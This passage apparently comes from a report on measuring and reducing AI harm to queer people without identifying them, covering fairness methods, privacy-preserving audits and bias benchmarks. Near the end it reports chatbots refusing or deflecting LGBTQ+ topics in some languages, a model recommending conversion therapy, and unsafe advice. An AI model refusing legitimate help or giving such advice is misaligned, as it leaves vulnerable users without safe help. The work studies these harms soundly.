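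Protecting a small group is difficult because the limit on the reweighting rises as the group shrinks, from 16 for a group of 20 percent to 361 for a group of 5 percent. Training may then put enormous weight on a handful of records, which may be typing errors or very unusual people. The researchers advised against using the method for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the group it protects may not be one that suffers discrimination.

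### A second model that looks for mistakes

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid chasing such outliers. Their method trains two models against each other. One learns the task, such as predicting income. The other, the adversary, looks at each record's features *x* and correct answer *y* and gives more weight to the kinds of record on which the first model does badly. The pair solve

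min over *θ* of max over *φ* of Σ *λ*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) × loss(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*),

where *θ* stands for the settings of the first model, *φ* for those of the adversary, and *λ* for the weight. With *n* records and an adversary score *f* for each, the weight is

*λᵢ* = 1 + *n* × *fᵢ* / Σ *f*.

Every record keeps a weight of at least 1, so all of them count in training the first model. In the experiments, the adversary was a simple linear model that could raise the weights only for broad patterns, such as a certain age combined with a certain income, and was less able to single out scattered mistakes.

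Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on data about income, law school results and reoffending. They removed race and sex from the training data and used them only to evaluate the results. The table shows the lowest AUC of any group.

| AUC of the worst-off group, in percent | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues' method | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 86.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
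| Law school | 79.0 | 68.3 | 79.8 |
| Reoffending | 67.4 | 61.6 | 65.8 |

The gains over ordinary training were small, and results on the reoffending data were slightly worse. Lahoti and colleagues suspected that the reoffending records were unreliable. Both fairness methods give more weight to apparent mistakes, even when the record is wrong rather than the prediction.

The method also depends on how well the rest of the data reveals the groups. A simple model could predict race from the other columns with 90 percent accuracy in the income data and 94 percent in the law school data, but only 61 percent in the reoffending data. Some of that accuracy may reflect the size of the majority, since a model that labeled everyone straight would be correct for about 95 percent of a typical population. Still, the pattern suggests that the method is more likely to help gay users who leave visible traces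 in the data than those who hide their orientation well, because the adversary has little information about the second group.

Unlike a proxy audit, the method does not label anyone. A high weight shows only that a record is difficult for the model. Developers should still delete the weights after training, because if most of the difficult records belonged to gay users, someone could use the weights to guess who is gay.

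Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, survey dozens of techniques for improving fairness when group data is missing or partial. They note that the worst-off group such techniques find may consist mainly of people whom the model happened to misclassify, and that protecting too many groups at once can make a model much worse. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that sorts people into groups without demographic data and trains a separate classifier for each, so that every group does best with its own. The researchers report fairer and more accurate results than from methods that used the real groups. But the method forms groups to improve its predictions, so the groups may have nothing to do with sexual orientation.

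None of these methods can show whether queer people were worse off before or after the method was used. Lahoti and colleagues knew that theirs worked because they had kept race and sex data for the final test, and they acknowledge that a company without such data would find it hard to check its results. A hospital could train its urgency software this way and truthfully say that it had tried to protect small groups, but it still wouldn't know whether its gay patients were waiting longer than others.

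### Training with labels for only some people

A hospital might get labels from a few willing patients. Tomar tested how much the missing labels matter by hiding race and sex from the training process for varying shares of people. The audit then recommended a different method in 37.3 percent of comparisons. Rerunning the whole audit with complete labels but a new random sample changed the recommendation more often, in 53.8 percent of comparisons. When everyone's labels were hidden, the methods that rely on race or sex produced the same model as ordinary training.

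So a modest share of labels may be enough for training. But Tomar always used complete labels to choose and evaluate the methods, so the experiment doesn't show that an audit can rely on a few volunteers. Race and sex also divide people into much larger groups than sexual orientation does. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients answered and 5 percent of those were gay, the hospital would have data on only 50 gay patients.

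### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness does away with groups altogether and requires software to treat similar people similarly. Formally, for any two people *i* and *j*,

*D*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *f*(*xⱼ*)) ≤ *L* × *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*),

where *d* measures how different the two people are, *D* measures how different their results are, and *L* is a fixed number. If *L* is 1 and two job applicants differ by 0.1, their scores may differ by at most 0.1. Two applicants with the same training and experience should therefore get nearly the same score even if one of them lists a gay choir among his hobbies.

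The hard part is choosing *d*. Someone has to decide that choirs don't count and years of experience do, but other cases are harder. A transgender applicant may have a gap in her CV because of medical treatment, or references under a former name. If *d* treats the gap as a real difference, the rule permits a lower score. Tomasev and colleagues point out that the measure can't include a group membership that nobody has recorded, so it would need many proxies to capture who is really similar. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still listed the choice of measure as a major obstacle, and added that imposing the same consistency on everyone can harm some groups more than others.

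The rule also doesn't require a model to treat people well. For example, a model that looks for patients who need PrEP might score two men with identical records, one of whom is gay but has never told his doctor. Giving both the same low score satisfies the rule, but the gay man never hears about the medicine.

Under a related idea, counterfactual fairness, the software's decision is fair if it would be the same if the person belonged to another group. Applying this directly requires knowing the person's group.

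### Answers that no single organisation can read

The remaining option is for a trusted third party, such as a university or charity, to hold people's real answers and report only group totals to the hospital using the software. This allows an accurate comparison without guessing who is queer. But the third party then has a file that could endanger the people in it, so their safety depends on the third party's staff and security, and on the courts that can order it to disclose the file.

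Cryptography can remove the file that records which patients are queer. In one simple design, each patient's phone splits their answer about sexual orientation into two random-looking numbers and sends one to the hospital and one to an independent body, so neither number alone reveals anything about the answer. If 1 means gay and 0 means straight, a gay patient's phone might send 6,381 to the hospital and 3,620 to the other body. These add up to 10,001, and dropping the ten thousands leaves 1. A straight patient's phone might send 6,381 and 3,619, which add up to 10,000 and leave 0.

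To measure the gap, the hospital sends the independent body the record numbers of all patients whom the software misjudged. Each side adds up its own numbers for those patients. The two sides then add their sums together and drop the ten thousands, which gives the number of gay patients among them, say 100. Doing the same for all patients gives the number of gay patients overall, say 500. The hospital then knows that the software misjudged about 20 percent of its gay patients, without knowing who any of them are.

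The protection lasts only while the two sides keep their numbers separate. A government that can give orders to both could reconstruct every answer, so the independent body should be in another country if the state is the threat. Patients also have to trust the arrangement enough to answer truthfully, which is hard for someone who has never told anyone they are queer. In the EU, the exception for detecting bias forbids passing the data to others, so it may not cover this design unless patients consent.

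In 2018 Chen and colleagues wrote that there was a lack of secure methods for measuring disparities with encrypted group data. Researchers have since proposed several such methods, including some that train a model on encrypted answers, but access to data remains an obstacle. Ramineni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that outside auditors often see only the software's decisions and get no data from the company.

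Totals can also reveal individual answers. If the hospital asked for the number of gay patients in a list of 200 people, and then in the same list without one man, the difference would show his answer. The independent body can refuse very short or overlapping lists, or both sides can agree to add random noise to every total, as in differential privacy.

Noise added to protect privacy distorts statistics about small groups most. Suppose a clinic has 40 gay patients, 8 of whom waited too long, and 960 other patients, 96 of whom did. If noise shifts each count by up to two, the rate for gay patients could be anywhere from 14 to 26 percent instead of 20, while the rate for the others would stay close to 10. Training a model with differential privacy has a similar effect, because the model may miss patterns that only a few people share.

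Leaving out the noise can put people's privacy at risk. Tomasev and colleagues cite research in which an attacker could sometimes work out whose data had been used to train a model adjusted for fairness. The adjustment increased this risk most for disadvantaged groups, because the model had to fit their few records more closely.

Clinics can partly avoid this dilemma by pooling their totals before anyone adds the noise. With ten such clinics and 400 gay patients in total, the same noise would leave the rate between 19 and 21 percent.

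## Testing AI systems for harm to queer people without identifying anyone

A hospital can compare its urgency software's error rates for gay and straight patients only if it knows which patients are gay. It can test the software without that information by using invented patients. A tester writes two files that are identical except that one man lives with his husband and the other with his wife, and runs both through the software. If the urgency scores differ, the spouse's gender caused the difference. Neither file describes a real person, so the test creates no list of gay patients that someone could steal.

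The test compares two files that differ in one word, so it misses other kinds of unfairness. Real gay patients' files may also contain more HIV tests, or a gap where someone stopped going to the doctor, and the software may mark them down for that.

### How a paired-sentence test works

Most published tests of this kind examine language models. A paired-sentence test uses two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Gay people are creative" and "Straight people are creative". The tester checks which sentence the model treats as more likely.

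A language model assigns probabilities to words based on the text around them. The test hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and records the probability the model gives to the correct word. It doesn't score "gay" and "straight" themselves, because one of them may simply be more common in the model's training text. The score of a sentence *S* is

score(*S*) = Σ log P(*uᵢ* | the rest of *S*),

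where the *uᵢ* are the shared words. Suppose the model gives "people" a probability of 0.3 and "are" 0.4 in both sentences, but gives "creative" 0.02 in the sentence about gay people and 0.01 in the other. The scores are about −6.0 and −6.7. The first is higher, so the model favours the stereotype in this pair. Models that write from left to right, as chatbots do, get a slightly different test in which they predict each shared word only from the words before it.

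The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, and 50 means it leans neither way overall. A slight preference counts as much as a strong one. A score of 50 doesn't prove that a model is harmless, since a model that linked insults equally to gay and straight people would also score 50.

### Stereotypes from a community survey

Earlier tests took their stereotypes from paid workers or volunteers drawn from the general public. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) built their test, *WinoQueer*, by asking 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. They defined harm broadly, from emotional discomfort to violence and lost jobs. They sorted the answers by identity and combined the most common stereotypes with 11 sentence patterns, 60 first names and nine identity labels to produce 45,540 sentence pairs.

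All 20 models tested scored above 50. The average was 66.5, so the models favoured the stereotype about twice as often as the alternative. Scores ranged from 56 to 80, and larger models were not clearly more biased than smaller ones. Averaged across the models, bias was strongest against asexual people (76) and weakest for the general label "queer" (60).

Felkner and colleagues also gave 16 of the models further training. Training on news articles about LGBTQ+ topics lowered the average score from 66 to 57, and training on tweets about the same topics lowered it to 50. That average is only partly reassuring, because some models ended up well below 50 and others stayed well above it. One fell to 37, meaning it linked the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people (those whose gender identity matches the gender recorded at birth). Researchers have not settled what such a score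 means for users.

Felkner and colleagues warn that a low score does not show that a model is free of stereotypes, though a high score is a sign of them. The score also does not measure how often a model would insult a user, because nobody uses the model during the test.

### The same test in Dutch and German

Stereotypes differ between countries. Beuk and Spanakis (2026), in *WinoQueer-NL*, translated the test into Dutch and asked 43 queer Dutch speakers whether they recognised the stereotypes. They kept 145 of 171 and added 22 that participants had reported, including "have blue hair" and "are creative". The average score across Dutch and multilingual models was about 50, which looks neutral, because opposite leanings cancelled out. Some models favoured the stereotype in up to 97 percent of pairs about transgender people and in only 6 percent of pairs about gay people.

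Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, compared a translated test with one based on local experience. Machine translation rendered "straight" as the German word for "not bent" roughly 10,000 times, and they had to correct such errors. They also surveyed 103 queer German speakers, who reported 430 experiences of bias, and turned these into 387 new test pairs. They ran both tests on eight models.

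| Average bias score of eight models | Translated pairs | Pairs from the German survey |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 64.6 | 63.5 |
| Non-binary | 68.7 | 35.7 |
| Asexual | 47.6 | 63.5 |
| Lesbian | 42.9 | 59.6 |
| Gay | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| All pairs | 49.3 | 56.3 |

The translated test suggests that these models are neutral overall, while the German one suggests a moderate bias. The results also differ on who is worst affected. Morch and Braun conclude that bias against transgender and non-binary people is consistently the strongest, but for non-binary people their survey pairs show the reverse. Some of the difference between the tests may be chance, because the German set is small, but it also shows how much a result can depend on who wrote the sentences.

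Morch and Braun point to another weakness that affects every version of the test. In ordinary texts, writers seldom call anyone "straight" or "cisgender", because they take it for granted. Those words appear mostly in discussions of queer topics, so they poorly represent how people write about the majority.

All three tests come from countries where same-sex relations are legal. They do not include stereotypes that circulate in Arabic or Wolof, which a model might repeat to someone in Cairo or Dakar.

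### Testing whole answers

Paired-sentence tests need a model's word probabilities, which companies often don't disclose for commercial models. Felkner and colleagues tested only open models, all small by current standards, and Morch and Braun left large models for later work. The scores therefore don't apply to the chatbots most people use in 2026.

Testers can instead give a model a question or the start of a sentence and judge what it writes. In a 2024 UNESCO study, researchers had models continue prompts about gay people. According to Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA People at Risk*, about 70 percent of the continuations by Meta's Llama 2 were negative, and some described gay people as criminals or outcasts. Companies usually train chatbots further to avoid such statements, so testing newer ones for crude hostility is probably less useful.

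GLAAD reported in June 2026 that an updated version of Llama 4 had recommended conversion "therapy", meaning attempts to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity (Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026)). This shows that a fairly recent model can give such advice, but not how often it does. Other researchers have found that language models can sound supportive of transgender people while repeating less obvious prejudice, and Datta and colleagues found image models that refused to guess who was gay but would draw gay stereotypes. A test that counts only refusals or slurs would miss both problems.

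### Using the right pronouns

Misgendering means referring to someone with words, such as "he" or "Mrs", that do not match their gender identity. It is easier to test for than stereotyping because the tester knows the right answer in advance. The MISGENDERED test, published in 2023, introduces an invented person and their pronouns in one sentence, then has the model fill in a missing pronoun in a second sentence. It covers five grammatical forms, such as "she", "her" and "herself", with ten sentence patterns for each.

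*Do They Understand Them?* (2025) gives the original results for models that received no worked examples:

| Pronouns the person had stated | Correct answers, in percent |
|---|---|
| "He" or "she" | 75.9 |
| Gender-neutral, such as "they" | 31.0 |
| Newer pronouns, such as "xe" | 7.6 |

The models failed even though the answer was in the sentence before. Newer pronouns are rare in training text, which probably explains much of the gap. These figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. Current chatbots follow written instructions far better, so the figures don't represent today's error rates.

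Most tests of gender bias don't cover transgender and non-binary people. *ProText* (2026) notes that many offer only "he" and "she", and introduces a test that uses longer texts. Longer texts matter because a model may get the first pronoun right and then switch to "he" three paragraphs later.

Misgendering can also out someone, for example when software that summarises a transgender woman's personnel file calls her "he" because an old certificate does. Testers could find this fault with an invented file, without any transgender employee having to come forward. Measuring how often it happens at real companies would require real files or complaints.

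### Banter that a filter scores as abuse

Some harm comes from software meant to protect people. Online platforms use filters to find abusive posts, and Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed one called Perspective that scores text for "toxicity". Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran it on the tweets of prominent American drag queens and white nationalists. It rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists'.

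The researchers attribute this to "mock impoliteness", joking insults among friends that help queer people cope with hostility. Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) gives the example of drag queens calling each other "bitch" as a term of endearment. A filter that reacts mainly to rude words will flag this but can give a good score to a white nationalist who writes politely. Tomasev and colleagues note that queer people have reclaimed other insults, including "queer" itself.

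This study used real posts instead of invented ones, and it didn't require finding out who was queer because drag queens perform under public stage names. But drag queens and white nationalists write about different things, so the study can't isolate the effect of the queer content as a pair of matched sentences would. It also measured scores rather than removals, and each platform decides what to do with a score. A human moderator might leave the post up.

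Later research found a similar pattern among ordinary, less famous users. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research in which software was more likely to misclassify tweets by non-binary users as toxic, and toxicity scores were higher for gender groups with less representation. The researchers had to sort users by gender to find this, so anyone who repeated the study in Russia would be compiling a list of people the police might want.

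### Advice where being gay is a crime

Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some valued chatbots because they had not yet come out to anyone, while others avoided them for fear of exposure. One respondent, who feared that the government might be tracking transgender people, wrote, "i try not to leave a record". People who are not out may therefore need the advice most and also have the most to lose if the conversation gets out.

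The obvious test would be to tell a chatbot that the user is gay and lives in, say, Senegal, ask for advice, and have people who know the country judge whether the advice is safe. No published study seems to have done this systematically. The closest studies each cover part of the problem.

In February 2024, Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues sent eight homophobic statements, such as "I am of the view that being gay is wrong", to ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini (*Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, 2024). They sent the statements either alone or after a few words about the speaker's country or religion. They repeated each version ten times on both chatbots, which gave 800 replies, and measured how many of the words openly supported LGBTQ+ people.

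| Speaker's stated background | ChatGPT 3.5: supportive words, in percent | Bard: supportive words, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 54 |
| Lives in Russia | 11 | 54 |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9 | 53 |
| Orthodox Christian | 8 | 28 |
| Conservative Muslim | 8 | 28 |

Both chatbots rarely or never endorsed the hostile view, but they supported gay people less when the speaker mentioned a religion. Bard often argued from human rights, and a fifth of its words did so when the speaker gave no background. ChatGPT tended to recommend respect for differing opinions. When the speaker was a conservative Muslim, 24 percent of ChatGPT's words treated the matter as one of cultural or religious difference, compared with 13 percent when the speaker gave no background.

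The speaker in this test is hostile, and no test used a gay Muslim speaker, so the figures don't show how a chatbot would respond to one. They do show that a few words about religion can change what a chatbot writes about homosexuality. A frightened user who mentions his faith might get a lecture on respecting different views when he needs help. Both products are long out of date, and the researchers wrote in English through an American internet connection.

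Supportive answers can also be unsafe. A reply telling a man in Riyadh that his feelings are natural and that he deserves to live openly would score well on support but could get him arrested. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens*, a review, warns that chatbots may advise people to come out to relatives who won't accept them. Researchers who interviewed 31 people, 18 of them LGBTQ+, found that chatbots often failed to grasp problems specific to LGBTQ+ people, and warned that this could lead to dangerous advice (Outrage Magazine).

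Chatbots seem to have some of the facts needed to give safe advice. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of eight chatbots short, neutral questions in 2025, in English and local languages, and had experts rate the answers. On LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt, several chatbots gave detailed accounts of prosecutions under morality laws, police entrapment online and forced medical examinations. The answers about Egypt, which also covered its elections, averaged 4.38 out of 5 for accuracy, among the highest of the 15 countries. The researchers attribute this to decades of human rights reporting on Egypt. Answers about a country with less coverage, such as Niger, might be less accurate.

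An AI system that can describe entrapment when a researcher asks about it may still fail to mention it when a man in Cairo writes that someone he met on an app wants to meet tonight. Dragomir and colleagues asked only for brief descriptions and didn't test detailed user stories.

A chatbot might also refuse to discuss the subject. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of prompts in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, lists attitudes towards LGBTQ+ issues among the topics that safety-trained models often refuse or deflect. This is the researchers' rating of the topic, not a refusal rate for people seeking help, but a refusal in these languages could leave someone with nowhere else to ask.

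The exposure of users is even less studied. GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, warned that models can detect who someone is from their questions, which is a real risk where being LGBTQ+ is illegal (Axios' *GLAAD's CEO says AI bias puts LGBTQ+ people at risk* (2026)). Her warning is a reasonable inference from what language models can deduce from text, but it isn't based on any test of deployed chatbots. A tester could check one form of this risk fairly easily by posing as an invented user who tells a chatbot that he is gay and later asks it for a letter to his parents. The tester would then check whether the letter reveals that he is gay.

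Paired inputs would suit the advice problem too. Two invented men, one in Paris and one in Dakar, write that someone is threatening to publish intimate photos of them. Going to the police is good advice for the man in Paris but may put the man in Dakar in prison. The tester would check whether the answers differ in the right way, whereas most fairness tests check whether answers stay the same. Experts would have to write the correct answers and keep them up to date, since an answer for Niger written in May 2026 would have been wrong by mid-June.

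Even if a chatbot passed such a test, the conversation would remain on the man's phone, where police could read it, just as they read the messages in Kaolack.

### Who writes the tests, and what it costs them

Tomasev and colleagues argue that queer people should help decide which harms to look for, and the survey-based tests are an attempt to let them. Participants reported stereotypes that the researchers might not have known, such as the Dutch one about blue hair. But audits cited by Hobbs and colleagues found that research on bias in language software often involves no queer people.

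Queer in AI, an organisation of queer people who work on AI, goes further by having members design the research. Several members carried out the chatbot survey by Hobbs and colleagues. They chose its three subjects (mental health, sexual health and relationships) partly from their own lives and partly from one researcher's work in community mental health centres. This makes a study more likely to cover things that matter, but it doesn't make researchers typical of the people they study. Someone with a university post and an openly queer professional circle faces different problems from a teenager in a village.

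In the other studies, participants had less control than the word "community" suggests. Felkner and colleagues let them identify the harms but sorted the answers themselves, used "gay" only for men and took most of the personal names from the US census. Such choices can introduce the researchers' own assumptions. Dutch participants could vote to remove stereotypes, and 26 were dropped because fewer than 30 percent of the people who gave a definite answer recognised them. However, only six to nine people rated each stereotype, so one or two could decide whether it was kept.

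Who holds the data and whether it can be withdrawn also matter to people at risk. Felkner and colleagues told participants that they would publish short excerpts and keep the full answers confidential. Beuk and Spanakis collected no demographic details beyond people's identities, to make it harder to recognise anyone. In both surveys people could skip questions or stop. Once they have submitted their answers, anonymity conflicts with withdrawal, because a researcher who doesn't know whose answer is whose can't delete one person's answer on request. After a dataset is published, researchers also can't delete other people's copies. For most participants anonymity is probably the better protection, provided the researchers tell them plainly, before they answer, that they won't be able to withdraw their answers later.

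A fair criticism of these surveys is that their volunteers were few and mostly lived in safer places. The four surveys had 295, 103, 73 and 43 participants. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were mostly American and that people from the Global South were heavily underrepresented, as were older people. Hobbs and colleagues began with respondents in many countries but then accepted only US residents, because the American answers had been better and they needed more transgender participants. They also dropped six people who had not answered mainly in English. These decisions made the data easier to use but the sample less representative of the people in most danger.

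Recruiting those people would put them at risk, because taking part can mark someone as queer, as in the Kenyan HIV survey. A description of a harmful incident can also identify the person who suffered it. Researchers can be exposed too. Queer in AI (2025) publishes the names and universities of its workshop's committee, which includes people in India, Mexico, Germany, Canada and the United States. A public list like that could be evidence under Senegal's new law, even though helping to run a workshop doesn't show that someone is queer.

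Testers can avoid some of this by building their scenarios from what others have published. Human Rights Watch's interviews and the court files that Afsaneh Rigot studied describe how police set traps, search phones and question suspects, and testers could base invented users on them without recruiting anyone in Egypt or Tunisia. Lawyers and people who have left those countries could check the scenarios and write the correct answers from abroad. Their knowledge may be a few years old, and someone still living there would catch mistakes they miss. Testers can ask that person about an invented man's problem instead of their own, and the person doesn't have to say why they know the answer.
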